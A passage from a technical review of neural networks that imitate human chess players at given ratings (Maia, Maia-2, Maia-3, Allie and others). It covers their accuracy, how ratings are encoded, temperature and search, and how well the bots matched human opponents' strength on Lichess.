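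It is less clear how much history Maia used. The paper gives 12 plies, Tang and colleagues give six positions, and Leela's format includes seven earlier positions. The benefit of including history is more certain, because Monroe and colleagues measured it again with a small version of Maia-3. Adding seven earlier positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and increasing the number to 31 brought no further gain. The gain was largest for weaker players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that recent moves reveal something about the person playing.

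Anyone who tests Maia must therefore supply the earlier positions, or it may appear less accurate than it is. *How Leela uses history planes* (Cooke, 2018) describes this problem in an early Leela network. Given only the current position, Leela played a move that lost its queen. With the preceding moves filled in, it castled instead. Siu and Istead's retest shows no sign of a large drop in accuracy from missing history. Using the network closest to each player's rating, they measured 51.4% accuracy on the released test data, close to the original results even though the data includes players outside the networks' range.

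### Predicting that a blunder is coming

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained separate models for a simpler task, predicting whether a player's next move will be a blunder without predicting the move itself. The training data came from the roughly 10% of Lichess games that already had Stockfish evaluations, and contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set had 9 million of each, so random guessing would be right half the time.

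One version of each model received only the position, while the other also received information available to a spectator, including the players' ratings, the share of time each had left and the engine's evaluation.

| Model | Position only | Position and game information |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Fully connected network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Residual convolutional network | 67.7% | 71.7% |

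The convolutional network, which resembles Maia's, outperformed the random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. This was partly because it trained on more data, as the random forest trained on only 3 million moves. The specialised models were far better at predicting blunders than the Maia networks themselves.

The extra information added 4 points to the best model's accuracy, but some of that gain may come from how a blunder is defined. Under the 10-point definition, a player whose chance of winning is below 10% cannot blunder. A model given the evaluation can therefore rule out blunders in those positions without having learned how people make mistakes.

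An accuracy of 71.7% on a balanced test would also be less impressive in a real game, where most moves are not blunders. Suppose one move in ten is a blunder and the model is right 71.7% of the time on both blunders and other moves. Only about 22% of its warnings would then precede a blunder. A coach could still use it to find positions worth studying, but most of the warnings a player received during a game would be false alarms.

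Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had occurred more than 10 times, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained models to predict whether more than 10% of the players who reached them had blundered. Using only the arrangement of the pieces, the best model was right 76.9% of the time on a balanced test. They suggest that pooling many people's decisions removes some of the noise in any one person's choice. However, this test also used a different kind of position, with almost none from the middle game, because exact positions recur mainly near the beginning and end of games.

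## Training one model that takes the rating as an input

Each of the nine Maia networks learned chess from scratch. Players rated 1200 and 1300 recapture pieces in much the same way, but the 1300 network could not use anything the 1200 network had learned about recapturing. None of the nine trained on games by players rated below 1100 or above the 1900s, or on games between players of clearly different strength.

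Tang and colleagues replaced the nine original Maia networks with one, Maia-2, which takes both players' ratings as inputs. It can learn what players of all ratings have in common from everyone's games, and then learn how the rating changes the move. They also trained a version using only games from before December 2019, the period available for the original Maia. This version trained on 1.18 billion positions, almost three times as many as any one of the nine networks but about a third of their combined total.

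Separate models can also share training, so each one need not start from scratch. Johnson (2026), in *ChessMimic*, trained one model from scratch on players rated in the 1800s, then briefly continued its training on each of 13 other rating bands. The 14 models cover ratings from below 1000 to above 2200. On 4.8 million positions, each from a different Blitz game of April 2026, they were more accurate than Maia-2 in every band. However, they also receive the last 12 plies and the player's remaining time, which Maia-2 does not, so the result doesn't show that separate models are better.

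### Coherence across ratings

Tang and colleagues built Maia-2 mainly to avoid the erratic changes from one original network to the next. They wanted coherent predictions, which change gradually as the rating rises, and defined two ways in which a model can achieve this in a given position:

- The model is monotonic if the probability it gives to the correct move increases with every step up in rating.
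- The model is transitional if its top choice is a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every higher rating.

In one example, a puzzle rated 1500, the player can give checkmate in one move. Maia-2 gave the mating move a probability of 0.22 at a rating of 1100, rising steadily to 0.45 at 1900, and the move was its top choice from 1500 up. The original network for 1100 found the mate, but the one for 1700 missed it.

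Over a sample of about 100,000 positions from December 2023, the results were as follows.

| | Original Maia | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic | 1% | 27% |
| Transitional | 17% | 22% |
| Transitional, weakest group | 13.3% | 22.6% |
| Transitional, middle group | 18.1% | 23.4% |
| Transitional, strongest group | 20.5% | 21.7% |

The monotonic test is very strict because even a tiny fall at any of the eight steps between the nine levels counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a model that moved in the right direction 85% of the time would pass in 27% of positions, and one that did so 56% of the time would pass in 1%. This rough calculation suggests that Maia-2 usually moved in the right direction from one level to the next, while the original networks did so only slightly more often than chance.

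The transitional figures are harder to interpret. A position does not count as transitional if the model's top choice is the best move at every rating or at none, yet the model's predictions can be coherent in both cases. A more informative figure would be the share of positions in which a model picks the best move at one rating but not at a higher one.

A model can also predict human moves correctly and still be incoherent. A beginner might make a correct capture automatically, an intermediate player might decline it for fear of a threat that isn't real, and an expert might recognize that the threat isn't real and capture. A model that matched all three would fail both coherence tests. Players probably improve smoothly in most positions, but a model could be smooth and still predict their moves wrongly, so coherence is only useful alongside accuracy.

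Tang and colleagues also changed one rating at a time and counted how often Maia-2's top choice changed. It changed in up to 22% of positions when they varied the player's own rating and in up to 6% when they varied the opponent's. The original Maia networks for 1100 and 1900 chose different moves 35% of the time. Some of that disagreement therefore probably came from training the networks separately, although the two comparisons used different positions and Maia-2 may understate how much skill matters.

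### Three ways to give a network a rating

Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories: below 1100, nine 100-point ranges, and 2000 or above. Each category has its own learned vector of 128 numbers. For every position, the network looks up one vector for the player to move and one for the opponent.

Before the ratings have any effect, 12 blocks of convolutional layers turn the current position into eight 8-by-8 grids, each representing some learned feature of the board. Two further blocks then combine these features by attention, an operation in which each item in a list gathers information from the others. Every item produces a query, a key and a value. The better one item's query fits another's key, the more of the other's value it takes in. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

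$$Q^* = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W^*, \qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^* K^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

Here e_a and e_o are the vectors for the active player and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, W* is a learned matrix, and d is the length of each key. A different rating changes the queries and therefore how much weight each feature receives, but the grids are the same for every rating. *Playing Dumb* examines what the rating changes inside Maia-2.

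Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point when Tang and colleagues removed Maia-2's attention blocks and simply joined the rating vectors to the encoded board. The model is also trained to predict the legal moves and details of the human move, such as which piece moved and whether it gave check. Removing this extra task lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points.

Categories have an obvious drawback. Maia-2 treats players rated 1499 and 1500 as different kinds of player, and those rated 1400 and 1499 as the same. Giving every rating its own vector would be worse, since there are few games at any exact rating and the network would have no reason to treat 1500 and 1505 as similar. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems in Allie by learning just two vectors, one for a weak player and one for a strong player, and blending them. For a rating k,

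$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

The blend is just the weak vector at k = 500 and just the strong vector at k = 3000. For a player rated 1500, γ is 1500/2500, or 0.6, so the blend is 0.6 times the weak vector plus 0.4 times the strong one. At 1505 the weights are 0.598 and 0.402.

Allie is a transformer, a network built mostly from attention layers. It represents a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model represents a text as a sequence of words. The sequence starts with the blended vectors for the two players, so every later prediction can use them. Zhang and colleagues initialised the network's 355 million parameters (adjustable weights) from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. The network never receives the board position and has to infer it from the moves. It does this reliably, since its top choice was a legal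 move in practically every position from human games and 99.9% of the time in games of random moves.

Maia-3 also blends a weak and a strong vector to represent a rating, but it takes board positions as input. Its transformer receives one item for each of the 64 squares, which records the piece on that square now and in each of the seven previous positions, followed by the two players' rating vectors. Monroe and colleagues set the ends of the rating scale at 0 and 5000, so γ, the weight on the weak vector, is (5000 − k)/5000 for a player rated k. A player rated 1500 gets 0.7 of the weak vector and 0.3 of the strong one.

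These weights differ from Allie's only because the two models' scales have different endpoints. In both models, the vectors for all ratings lie on a straight line, and each rating corresponds to a position along it. Tang and colleagues had chosen categories because play does not change in proportion to rating. A model with a blended input can also learn this, because its later layers can turn equal steps along the line into unequal changes in play. Monroe and colleagues note that a plain number would work equally well, but they prefer vectors because these could also represent an individual's style.

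Maia-3 has two other features suited to chess. Ordinary attention has no built-in information about where the squares are, so the network generates a table for each position that adjusts how strongly each square attends to every other. For example, a rook's square can attend more to the squares the rook could reach. Replacing these tables with simpler ways of encoding the squares' locations lowered the accuracy of a 5-million-parameter version from 55.4% to 54.7% or less. At the output, the network scores each move by matching its starting square with its destination.

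### Where the accuracy came from

The common Blitz set allows a direct comparison. The figures are those that Monroe and colleagues report.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 2020 Maia network | – | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

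Allie gains another 0.2 points from a search that also makes it play at closer to the intended strength.

Merging the networks made the predictions much more coherent but accounts for little of the rise in accuracy. Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 gained almost 2 points over its nearest rival on the 2020 test positions, but that rival was the 1500 network used for players of every strength. Choosing the best of the three networks they list for each group of players gives an average of 52.4%, which reduces Maia-2's lead to 0.8 points. The version of Maia-2 restricted to older games leads by only 0.3 points, close to the 0.4-point gain on the common set, and is slightly behind the 1900 network for the strongest group.

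Maia-2 achieved this without the earlier positions that its predecessors received. Tang and colleagues dropped them because, in principle, the current position contains everything a player needs to choose a good move, and they thought earlier positions had at most a small effect on human choices. Using a single position also made training more efficient and let the model handle puzzles, which have no preceding game.

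Maia-3 gained 1.4 points of accuracy from seeing seven earlier positions, which suggests that leaving out the game's history lowers accuracy considerably. A model that uses history can still be used on puzzles, which come without it. Monroe and colleagues hid a random amount of the history in 5% of training examples so that the model would learn to cope without it, and this lowered accuracy by less than 0.05 points.

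The published figures allow a rough account of the 5.1 points between Maia-2 and Maia-3:

| Change | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | |
| Maia-3 design and training data, 5 million parameters, no history | 54.0% | 2.0 |
| Seven earlier positions added | 55.4% | 1.4 |
| 23 million parameters | 56.6% | 1.2 |
| 79 million parameters | 57.1% | 0.5 |

The first step combines several changes, including a switch from Rapid to Blitz games that favours Maia-3 on a Blitz test. The gains from the other steps are easier to attribute to specific changes, though a different order might have divided the gains differently.

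Including history improved predictions most for weak players, while enlarging the network improved them several times more for strong players than for weak ones. For the strongest players, Maia-3 was up to 5 points more accurate than any earlier model without search.

The later model *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) gained much more from move history than Maia-3 did, probably because its version without history had not learned to use the board well. Adding the last 20 moves to a network similar to Maia-2 raised accuracy by 5.0 to 5.4 points in every one of 11 rating categories. But the version without history reached only 47.6%, and it did especially badly at the start of the game. In the first ten plies, history and clock information together raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 52.1%. The earlier moves can usually be worked out from the position at that stage, so a list of them should add little. Maia-3's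 test started from a much stronger model, so its gain of 1.4 points is a better estimate of what history is worth.

Most of the useful information in the move history came from recent moves, as it did for Maia-3. When Kumar S cut the history from 20 moves to five, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

### Models since Maia-3

Most models published since spring 2026 do not beat Maia-3. Siu and Istead adapted a Leela network to follow written descriptions of the players, and it matched 55.5% of moves on the common set. Johnson's models, with 9 million parameters each, fall between the small and medium versions of Maia-3. Kumar S reports 55.2% but compares it only with Maia-2's published figures, which were measured on other positions.

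The exception is the model that Dziwniel and Lu published in November 2026. It has the same design as Maia-3 and about the same number of parameters, but adds four items to the 64 squares, which represent the time control, each player's remaining time and the time spent on the last eight plies. Each vector for remaining time is a blend of two learned vectors, as the rating vectors are. On games from May 2026, which neither model had trained on, it was ahead of Maia-3 in every comparison.

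| Test positions | Maia-3 | With clock |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3's usual filters | 57.46% | 57.88% |
| All Blitz positions | 57.04% | 57.60% |
| Bullet, Blitz and Rapid | 55.45% | 56.79% |

The lead in the first comparison, which is the fairest to Maia-3, is 0.42 points. This is statistically clear but small, and the newer model also had more recent training data.

To isolate the effect of the clock, Dziwniel and Lu trained two 23-million-parameter models in the same way, one with clock information and one without. Clock information added 0.73 points overall, 0.58 when players had more than half their time left and 2.45 when they had less than 5%. So the clock alone could account for the whole lead under Maia-3's filters. The benefit also grew with skill, from 0.61 points for players rated 1200 to 1500 to 0.91 for those rated 2100 to 2500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that strong players manage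 their time more systematically.

Their test covers only ratings from 1200 to 2500. It leaves out the strongest players, for whom Maia-3 made its largest gains, and the weakest, whose moves are hardest to predict.

### Is weak play impossible to predict?

Despite all these changes, the best accuracy has risen by less than 2 points since Allie. Monroe and colleagues think that models of weak and intermediate players are close to a limit. They attribute some of a model's errors to the task itself, because players in the same situation choose different moves, and no model can remove that uncertainty. The remaining errors come from the model's shortcomings, and a better model would reduce them.

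According to Monroe and colleagues, the ideas behind weak play are simple enough for a small network to learn, but weak players apply them so inconsistently that accuracy stops rising at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves depend on deeper features of the position, which only a large network can learn. This would explain why a larger network helps mainly with strong players. It would also mean that most of the remaining room for improvement is in predicting strong players' moves, where Monroe and colleagues recommend that future work concentrate.

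The evidence for a limit on how well weak players can be predicted is indirect, mainly curves showing that larger networks are barely better at predicting them. Such curves flatten when the remaining errors are random, but also when the network lacks information it needs. For example, adding seven earlier positions helped most with weak players, so a researcher who had only tried larger networks without history might have wrongly concluded that these players could not be predicted any better. Monroe and colleagues describe history as reducing the uncertainty in the task itself, which means that the limit depends on the information the model is given.

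The identity of the player could matter in the same way. Suppose that in some position half of all players rated 1000 take a pawn and half retreat. However large it is, a model given only the rating can be right at most 50% of the time. It may be that every player might do either. But if half of them always take and the other half always retreat, a model that is also given the player's identity could be right every time.

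Researchers could tell the two cases apart by comparing the same player's choices in this position on two occasions. The choices would agree half the time in the first case and always in the second. Comparing different players of the same rating wouldn't help, because pairs would agree half the time in either case. The argument depends on how consistently players at each rating repeat their own choices.

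Repeated positions would also give a direct estimate of the highest accuracy possible for a model whose only information about the player is the rating. In any position that many players of one rating have reached, this limit is the share who played the most common move. Johnson's *ChessMimic* already stores how often players in each rating band chose each move in positions that occurred more than 1,000 times with the same 12 preceding plies. If Maia-3's accuracy in those positions were close to the limit for weak players and well below it for strong ones, that would support the explanation.

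Positions that recur so often come mainly from the opening, where players rely on memory, so the result might not hold for the rest of the game. A better experiment would show unfamiliar middle-game positions to many players at each level, then show the same players those positions again some weeks later. Until then, 50% is best treated as the point where current models stop improving on weak players.

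It is also unclear whether the strongest players' moves are easier or harder to predict. Siu and Istead found that accuracy generally rises with both players' ratings, which fits the idea that strong players are more consistent, but Maia-3's accuracy drops above 2600. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the best possible accuracy falls there too. A shortage of data could also explain the drop, since there are few games at that level and the training procedure puts them all in one bin.

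### Ratings outside the training data

Maia Chess offers its current model for Lichess ratings from 600 to 2600, the same range as Maia-3's 100-point training bins. Users of these models can usually enter other numbers, and the result depends on how the input is designed.

Maia-2 groups all ratings below 1100 into one category and all ratings from 2000 up into another, and its predictions are the same for every rating within a category. Asking for a player rated 2700 therefore returns a blend of everyone above 2000, most of whom are far weaker. The categories at least make this limitation clear.

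A blended vector changes with every rating, even if the training data contained no players at that rating. Allie's formula gives a rating of 3500 a weight of −0.2 on the weak vector and 1.2 on the strong one. In Maia-3 the weights for 3500 are 0.3 and 0.7, which stay between 0 and 1 only because the scale runs to 5000. Neither model had human games at that level to learn from. Monroe and colleagues call the vector at 5000 "engine-level", but they trained Maia-3 on human games, so it never learned from an engine's moves. The weak end of Allie's scale is also extrapolated, because its training games date from 2022, when no Lichess rating could fall below 600.

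A model given ratings outside its training data may not continue the trend within that data. When Siu and Istead gave their model ratings far below those in its training games, it partly reverted to stronger play. They had built the model around a Leela network with fixed weights, and they suspect that it falls back on that network's strong moves where it has few games by weak players to learn from. Maia-3 contains no such engine, so it might behave differently, but extending the line of rating vectors does not guarantee weaker moves.

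Some requests also have no clear meaning. Lichess does not allow ratings below 400, so it has no moves by 200-rated players to check predictions against. One could define a 200-rated player as someone who would score about 24% against a player rated 400, but many ways of playing badly would produce that score. Similarly, a model could meet such a definition of a 3500-rated player by winning often enough, without playing like any human.

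Two ratings can also each be common but rarely paired. Players rated 1100 seldom play those rated 2300, for example. When Tang and colleagues tested Maia-2 on games between players of different strengths, they left out the most uneven pairings because there were too few of those games. Maia-2's predictions for such games depend mostly on what it learned from closer matches.

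## Turning predictions into play at the intended strength

A move predictor gives a probability to every legal move, but a bot has to play one. The rule for choosing that move can change the bot's strength by hundreds of rating points, even when the predictions stay the same. So a model that accurately predicts the moves of 1100-rated players may not play at 1100 itself.

### Top choice, sampling and temperature

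The two simplest rules for choosing a move are to play the model's top choice and to sample from its predicted probabilities. Suppose that in some position, 40% of players at a given level find the right move, and 20% make each of three different errors. A bot with a perfect model of these players matches their 60% error rate if it samples, but always finds the right move if it plays the top choice.

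In position B, a pawn looks free but capturing it is a mistake. Half of the players capture, 30% find the right move and 20% make some other error. As before, a bot that samples errs as often as the players, 70% of the time. But a bot that always plays the top choice now errs every time, because the top choice is the capture. Always playing the top choice therefore removes errors that are spread over many moves, but not an error that is the most common move.

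Temperature gives a range of rules between these two. A bot with temperature T plays move i with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where p_i is the model's probability for that move. A temperature of 1 is ordinary sampling, and as T approaches 0 the bot plays the top choice almost every time. At T = 0.5 in position A, the right move has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and each error has 0.2² = 0.04, so the right move's probability is 0.16/0.28, or 57%.

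| Temperature | Right move in position A | Right move in position B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 11% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling can turn a model's small errors into absurd moves. If a network wrongly gives a total of 1% to absurd moves in every position, a bot that samples 40 moves has about a one-in-three chance of playing at least one of them. A common remedy, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely moves until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 95%, and discards the rest. This also discards rare mistakes that people really make. CSSLab's *Maia-3* software lets users set the rating, the temperature and the top-p threshold.

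### The Maia bots on Lichess

Three of the original Maia networks play on Lichess as the bots maia1, maia5 and maia9, which learned from games by players in the 1100, 1500 and 1900 rating bands. CSSLab recommends running the networks without search. They then always play the same move in a given position, so the bots use opening books, which are collections of prepared opening moves, to vary their games.

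The bots' ratings show how strong this makes them. Two of the networks are also fixed reference points in chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard of language models. chessbenchllm set those two networks' ratings from thousands of Classical games on Lichess. The other ratings below were recorded at different times and change slightly as the bots play.

| Bot | Training band | Speed | Rating | Source |
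|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100 | Blitz | 1469 | Lichess |
| maia1 | 1100 | Rapid | 1510 | Lichess |
| maia1 | 1100 | Classical | 1628 | chessbenchllm |
| maia5 | 1500 | Rapid | 1662 | Lichess |
| maia9 | 1900 | Blitz | 1686 | Lichess |
| maia9 | 1900 | Classical | 1816 | chessbenchllm |

The bot maia1 has a Blitz rating of 1469, about 320 points above the middle of its training band of 1100 to 1199. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives it a similar Blitz rating of 1487. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1100 would score about 11% against it at 1469. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing maia1 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The bot still makes many mistakes, as expected if many players at that level share them.

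They also write that every Maia plays above its training range, but maia9 plays more than 200 points below its band in Blitz and about 85 below in Classical. The training bands of maia1 and maia9 are 800 points apart, while the bots' ratings are only about 200 apart. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, noticed the same shortfall except in Bullet games, where people have little time to calculate and rely more on intuition. A network without search has to choose a move without calculating ahead, while a player rated 1900 can work out some good moves. At that level, averaging away mistakes may no longer make up for the lack of calculation.

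Bot ratings are an imperfect measure of strength against typical players, because people choose to play these bots and anyone who finds a winning line against a predictable opponent can repeat it. This could lower all three bots' ratings, but it probably doesn't explain why maia1 and maia9 have such similar ratings.

### Outplaying the training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built Allie, studied how a model can become stronger than every player it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the written moves of Lichess games from 2023, one character at a time. The models received no board, rules or player ratings. Each learned only from games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

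To measure the models' strength, the team first rated three levels of Stockfish at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play the Maia bots on Lichess. Each model then played 100 games against each level, forfeiting any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, which amounts to playing the top choice, the models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They surpassed the players they imitated only at low temperatures. The model with a cutoff of 1500 did not surpass its players.

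The paper proves that a low temperature is necessary under some simplifying assumptions. If a model reproduces the players' probabilities exactly and samples from them, its expected result in any position is the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best of them. Lowering the temperature helps if the players' most common choice is better than the typical choice of even the best player. The proofs apply the temperature slightly differently from the formula above, but both versions lead to the top choice as the temperature approaches 0.

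The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at the lowest temperature and compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's average estimate of the chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gain was small in most positions but more than 5 percentage points in some. One would expect this if weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

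Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity in its data. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, and found the most variety in the 1000 data, less in the 1300 data and the least in the 1500 data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. In that case, a majority vote among players rated 1500 would leave most of their errors in place.

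The evidence for this is limited, since many of these positions come from the opening, where variety might fall just because better players know more theory. Another possibility is that these models, which have to work out the board from text, could not play much above 1500 whatever data they were trained on. That would also explain why the 1000 and 1300 models ended up at about the same level. The maia5 model, which is given the board position, has a Rapid rating of 1662 after training on games by players rated in the 1500s. This suggests that playing a model's top choice can still result in stronger play than those players' own, although Rapid ratings tend to be higher than Blitz ratings for the same strength.

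Temperature can also greatly affect the strength of other chess networks that play without search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), lowering the temperature by an amount that varied with the position raised one such network's rating in sampled play by 361 Elo points.

### Search guided by a human model

Lowering the temperature cannot fix an error that most players share, as position B shows. Search can, because it examines what happens after each move. Ordinary search would also find moves that no human would consider, so Jacob and colleagues looked for ways to search without straying far from human play. The principle is easiest to see in a rule that gives each move a probability

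$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where p(a) is the human model's probability for move a, Q(a) is the move's value according to the search, and λ sets how closely to follow the human model. This rule maximises the average value of the moves minus λ times a penalty for departing from the human probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

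Suppose the search estimates the chance of winning in position B at 0.4 after the capture, 0.6 after the right move and 0.5 after the other error. With λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.7 for the capture, 0.3 × e³ ≈ 6.0 for the right move and 0.2 × e^2.5 ≈ 2.4 for the other error. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities in the third row.

| λ | Capture | Right move | Other error |
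|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 89% | 8% |

At λ = 0.2, a brilliant move that only one player in a thousand would consider still has a probability of only about 0.2%, even if it gives a winning chance of 0.65. The search therefore mostly chooses among moves that people already play.

Jacob and colleagues used a method that follows a rule of this form in the long run for the board game Diplomacy, in which players move simultaneously. For chess, they used Monte Carlo tree search with the Maia networks' policy and value outputs. The constant c, which multiplies the policy term in the search formula, acts much like λ. A large c keeps the search close to the predicted probabilities of human moves, and a small c lets differences in value dominate. With 50 visits per move, the search matched human moves as follows.

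| Network and players | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

The best setting added 0.2 percentage points for players in the 1100 band and 1.1 for those in the 1900 band. A smaller c also matched stronger players best. Both results fit the idea that stronger players calculate more and care about smaller differences between moves. They also help explain why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made predictions worse. According to Jacob and colleagues, the earlier test used settings meant for a standard engine, which gave too little weight to the human probabilities.

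Search had a much larger effect on strength. For each search setting, Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games between the 1900 network with search and the same network without it, with both sides sampling moves at temperature 1. With some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of the games and also predicted human moves better. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, which would be enough to make up for maia9's shortfall. But the opponent sampled its moves, so it was probably weaker than the Lichess bot, which plays the network's top choice. They also did not test the search against people.

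*Matilda* uses search differently, to improve predictions for very strong players. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, and a small network uses these evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In Blitz games by players rated 3000 or above, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gains were tiny for players rated between 2500 and 2800, but the Blitz positions in that range had no Stockfish evaluations, so this result doesn't show whether search would have helped.

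Cheating is a particular worry at the highest ratings, since an engine can more easily predict a player who secretly uses one. Bots and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made up at least three quarters of the original data above 3000. Matilda's tests exclude them, and its predictions improved for 91% of the 105 remaining players. The improvement was greatest where Maia-3's top choice had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. The paper takes this as a sign of human calculation, but undetected engine users would avoid such moves too.

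### Allie's games against people

Zhang and colleagues tested search in games against people by putting four versions of Allie on Lichess, along with the Maia networks. Together the bots played 7,483 Blitz games against 2,412 people. Three versions of Allie took the opponent's rating as their own:

- The sampling version chose moves at temperature 1, without search.
- The fixed-search version added a Monte Carlo tree search of 50 visits for every move.
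- The adaptive-search version used more visits where Allie predicted that a person would think for longer, with the same average of 50.

The fourth version played the top choice for a player rated 2500, whoever the opponent was. The Maia bot used the network for the rating closest to the opponent's.

If one visit equaled a tenth of a second, for example, the adaptive version would make 20 visits when it predicted that a person would think for two seconds, and 120 when it predicted 12 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also increased c with the size of the search, so that more visits would not make the bot's moves less like a human's.

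To measure how well each bot matched its opponents, they sorted the players into groups 200 rating points wide. For each group, they estimated the bot's rating from its results and calculated the gap between that estimate and the players' average rating. A perfectly matched bot would have a gap of zero in every group.

| Bot | Average gap | Largest gap | Rating against 1100-rated players | Rating against 2500-rated players |
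|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |
| Fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Nearest Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Top choice at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |

The adaptive version came closest to its opponents' strength on average, but the best version depends on the opponent's rating. Against players rated 1100, sampling without search was 34 points too strong, compared with 96 for the adaptive version. Against players rated above 2400, sampling scored 11.1%. The top-choice version also lost three quarters of its games against these players, so a low temperature and a high rating input were not enough to match them.

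The top-choice version's large average gap is weak evidence about top choices in general, because that version always imitated a player rated 2500. It was included to show how strong Allie could be without search. A fairer comparison with sampling would have had the top-choice version imitate a player at each opponent's rating.

Move-matching accuracy barely reflected these differences in strength. Both search versions matched 55.9% of human moves, but the adaptive version was 210 points stronger against players rated 2500. Sampling was almost 400 points weaker than adaptive search, although the network without search matched only 0.2 percentage points fewer moves. A few decisive mistakes can lose a game while hardly affecting the average over all moves.

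Part of the measured gaps must be due to chance. If the games were split evenly among the five bots and eight rating groups, each gap would rest on about 190 games and have a standard error of around 25 points. Even a perfectly matched bot would then have an average gap of about 20 points. The difference between 49 and 80 is less certain than the difference between adaptive search and sampling against the strongest players. Zhang and colleagues call Allie's strength at 2500 grandmaster-level, but 2500 is a Lichess Blitz rating, which does not correspond to the FIDE ratings used for that title.

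After their games, 28.9% of players strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. The difference was larger for enjoyment, at 38.6% compared with 27.5%. Several players praised Allie for making the sort of mistakes people make. One player rated 2038, who faced the sampling version, complained that "the dropped piece seemed to come out of nowhere". Sampling can cause this kind of error because it occasionally picks an improbable move.

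Players also complained about blunders late in the game, although Allie's predictions were most accurate there. Both could be true, since a bot can predict most endgame moves correctly and still lose by sampling one bad move. But the players all knew they were playing a bot, which may have made them look for flaws. Zhang and colleagues suggest a test in which players do not know whether their opponent is human.

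### Thinking time and resignation

Allie has a separate output that predicts how many seconds a person would spend on the next move. Its predictions correlated at 0.697 with the real times, so they account for about half of the variation. They tended to be too short, especially when people thought for a long time. Training minimised the squared error, which favours predicting the average time for similar positions. If people usually move in two seconds but sometimes take 20, a bot that waits for the average time will rarely reproduce the long pauses. Sampling from a range of likely times would be more lifelike, for the same reason that sampling moves is.

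Some players noticed Allie pausing over moves that needed no thought. One wrote that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook at the end of a combination, when a person who had planned the combination would have taken it immediately. Allie predicts the delay from the moves so far and doesn't carry a plan from one turn to the next.

Allie treats resignation as another possible move. In the tests, it resigned if it gave resigning a higher probability than any legal move and predicted a result below −0.9, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of those where they played on.

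Because people resign at most once in a game, even a rate of 0.1% matters. If half of all games end in resignation and the average game lasts 75 plies, people resign in one position out of 150. About 85% of Allie's resignations would then come at the same point as the human's. Many of the others probably come a move or two early in lost positions, which an opponent would hardly notice. One player said that Allie resigned exactly when a person would, but another had never managed to make it resign.

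### Choosing a rule for the purpose

The model's most probable move is the best prediction of a single move, and search can improve that prediction slightly for strong players. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adaptive search predicted moves better than the network alone for players rated about 2300 and above. A coach who wants to warn a player about likely mistakes might also look at the second and third most probable moves, since a mistake can be common without being the most common move.

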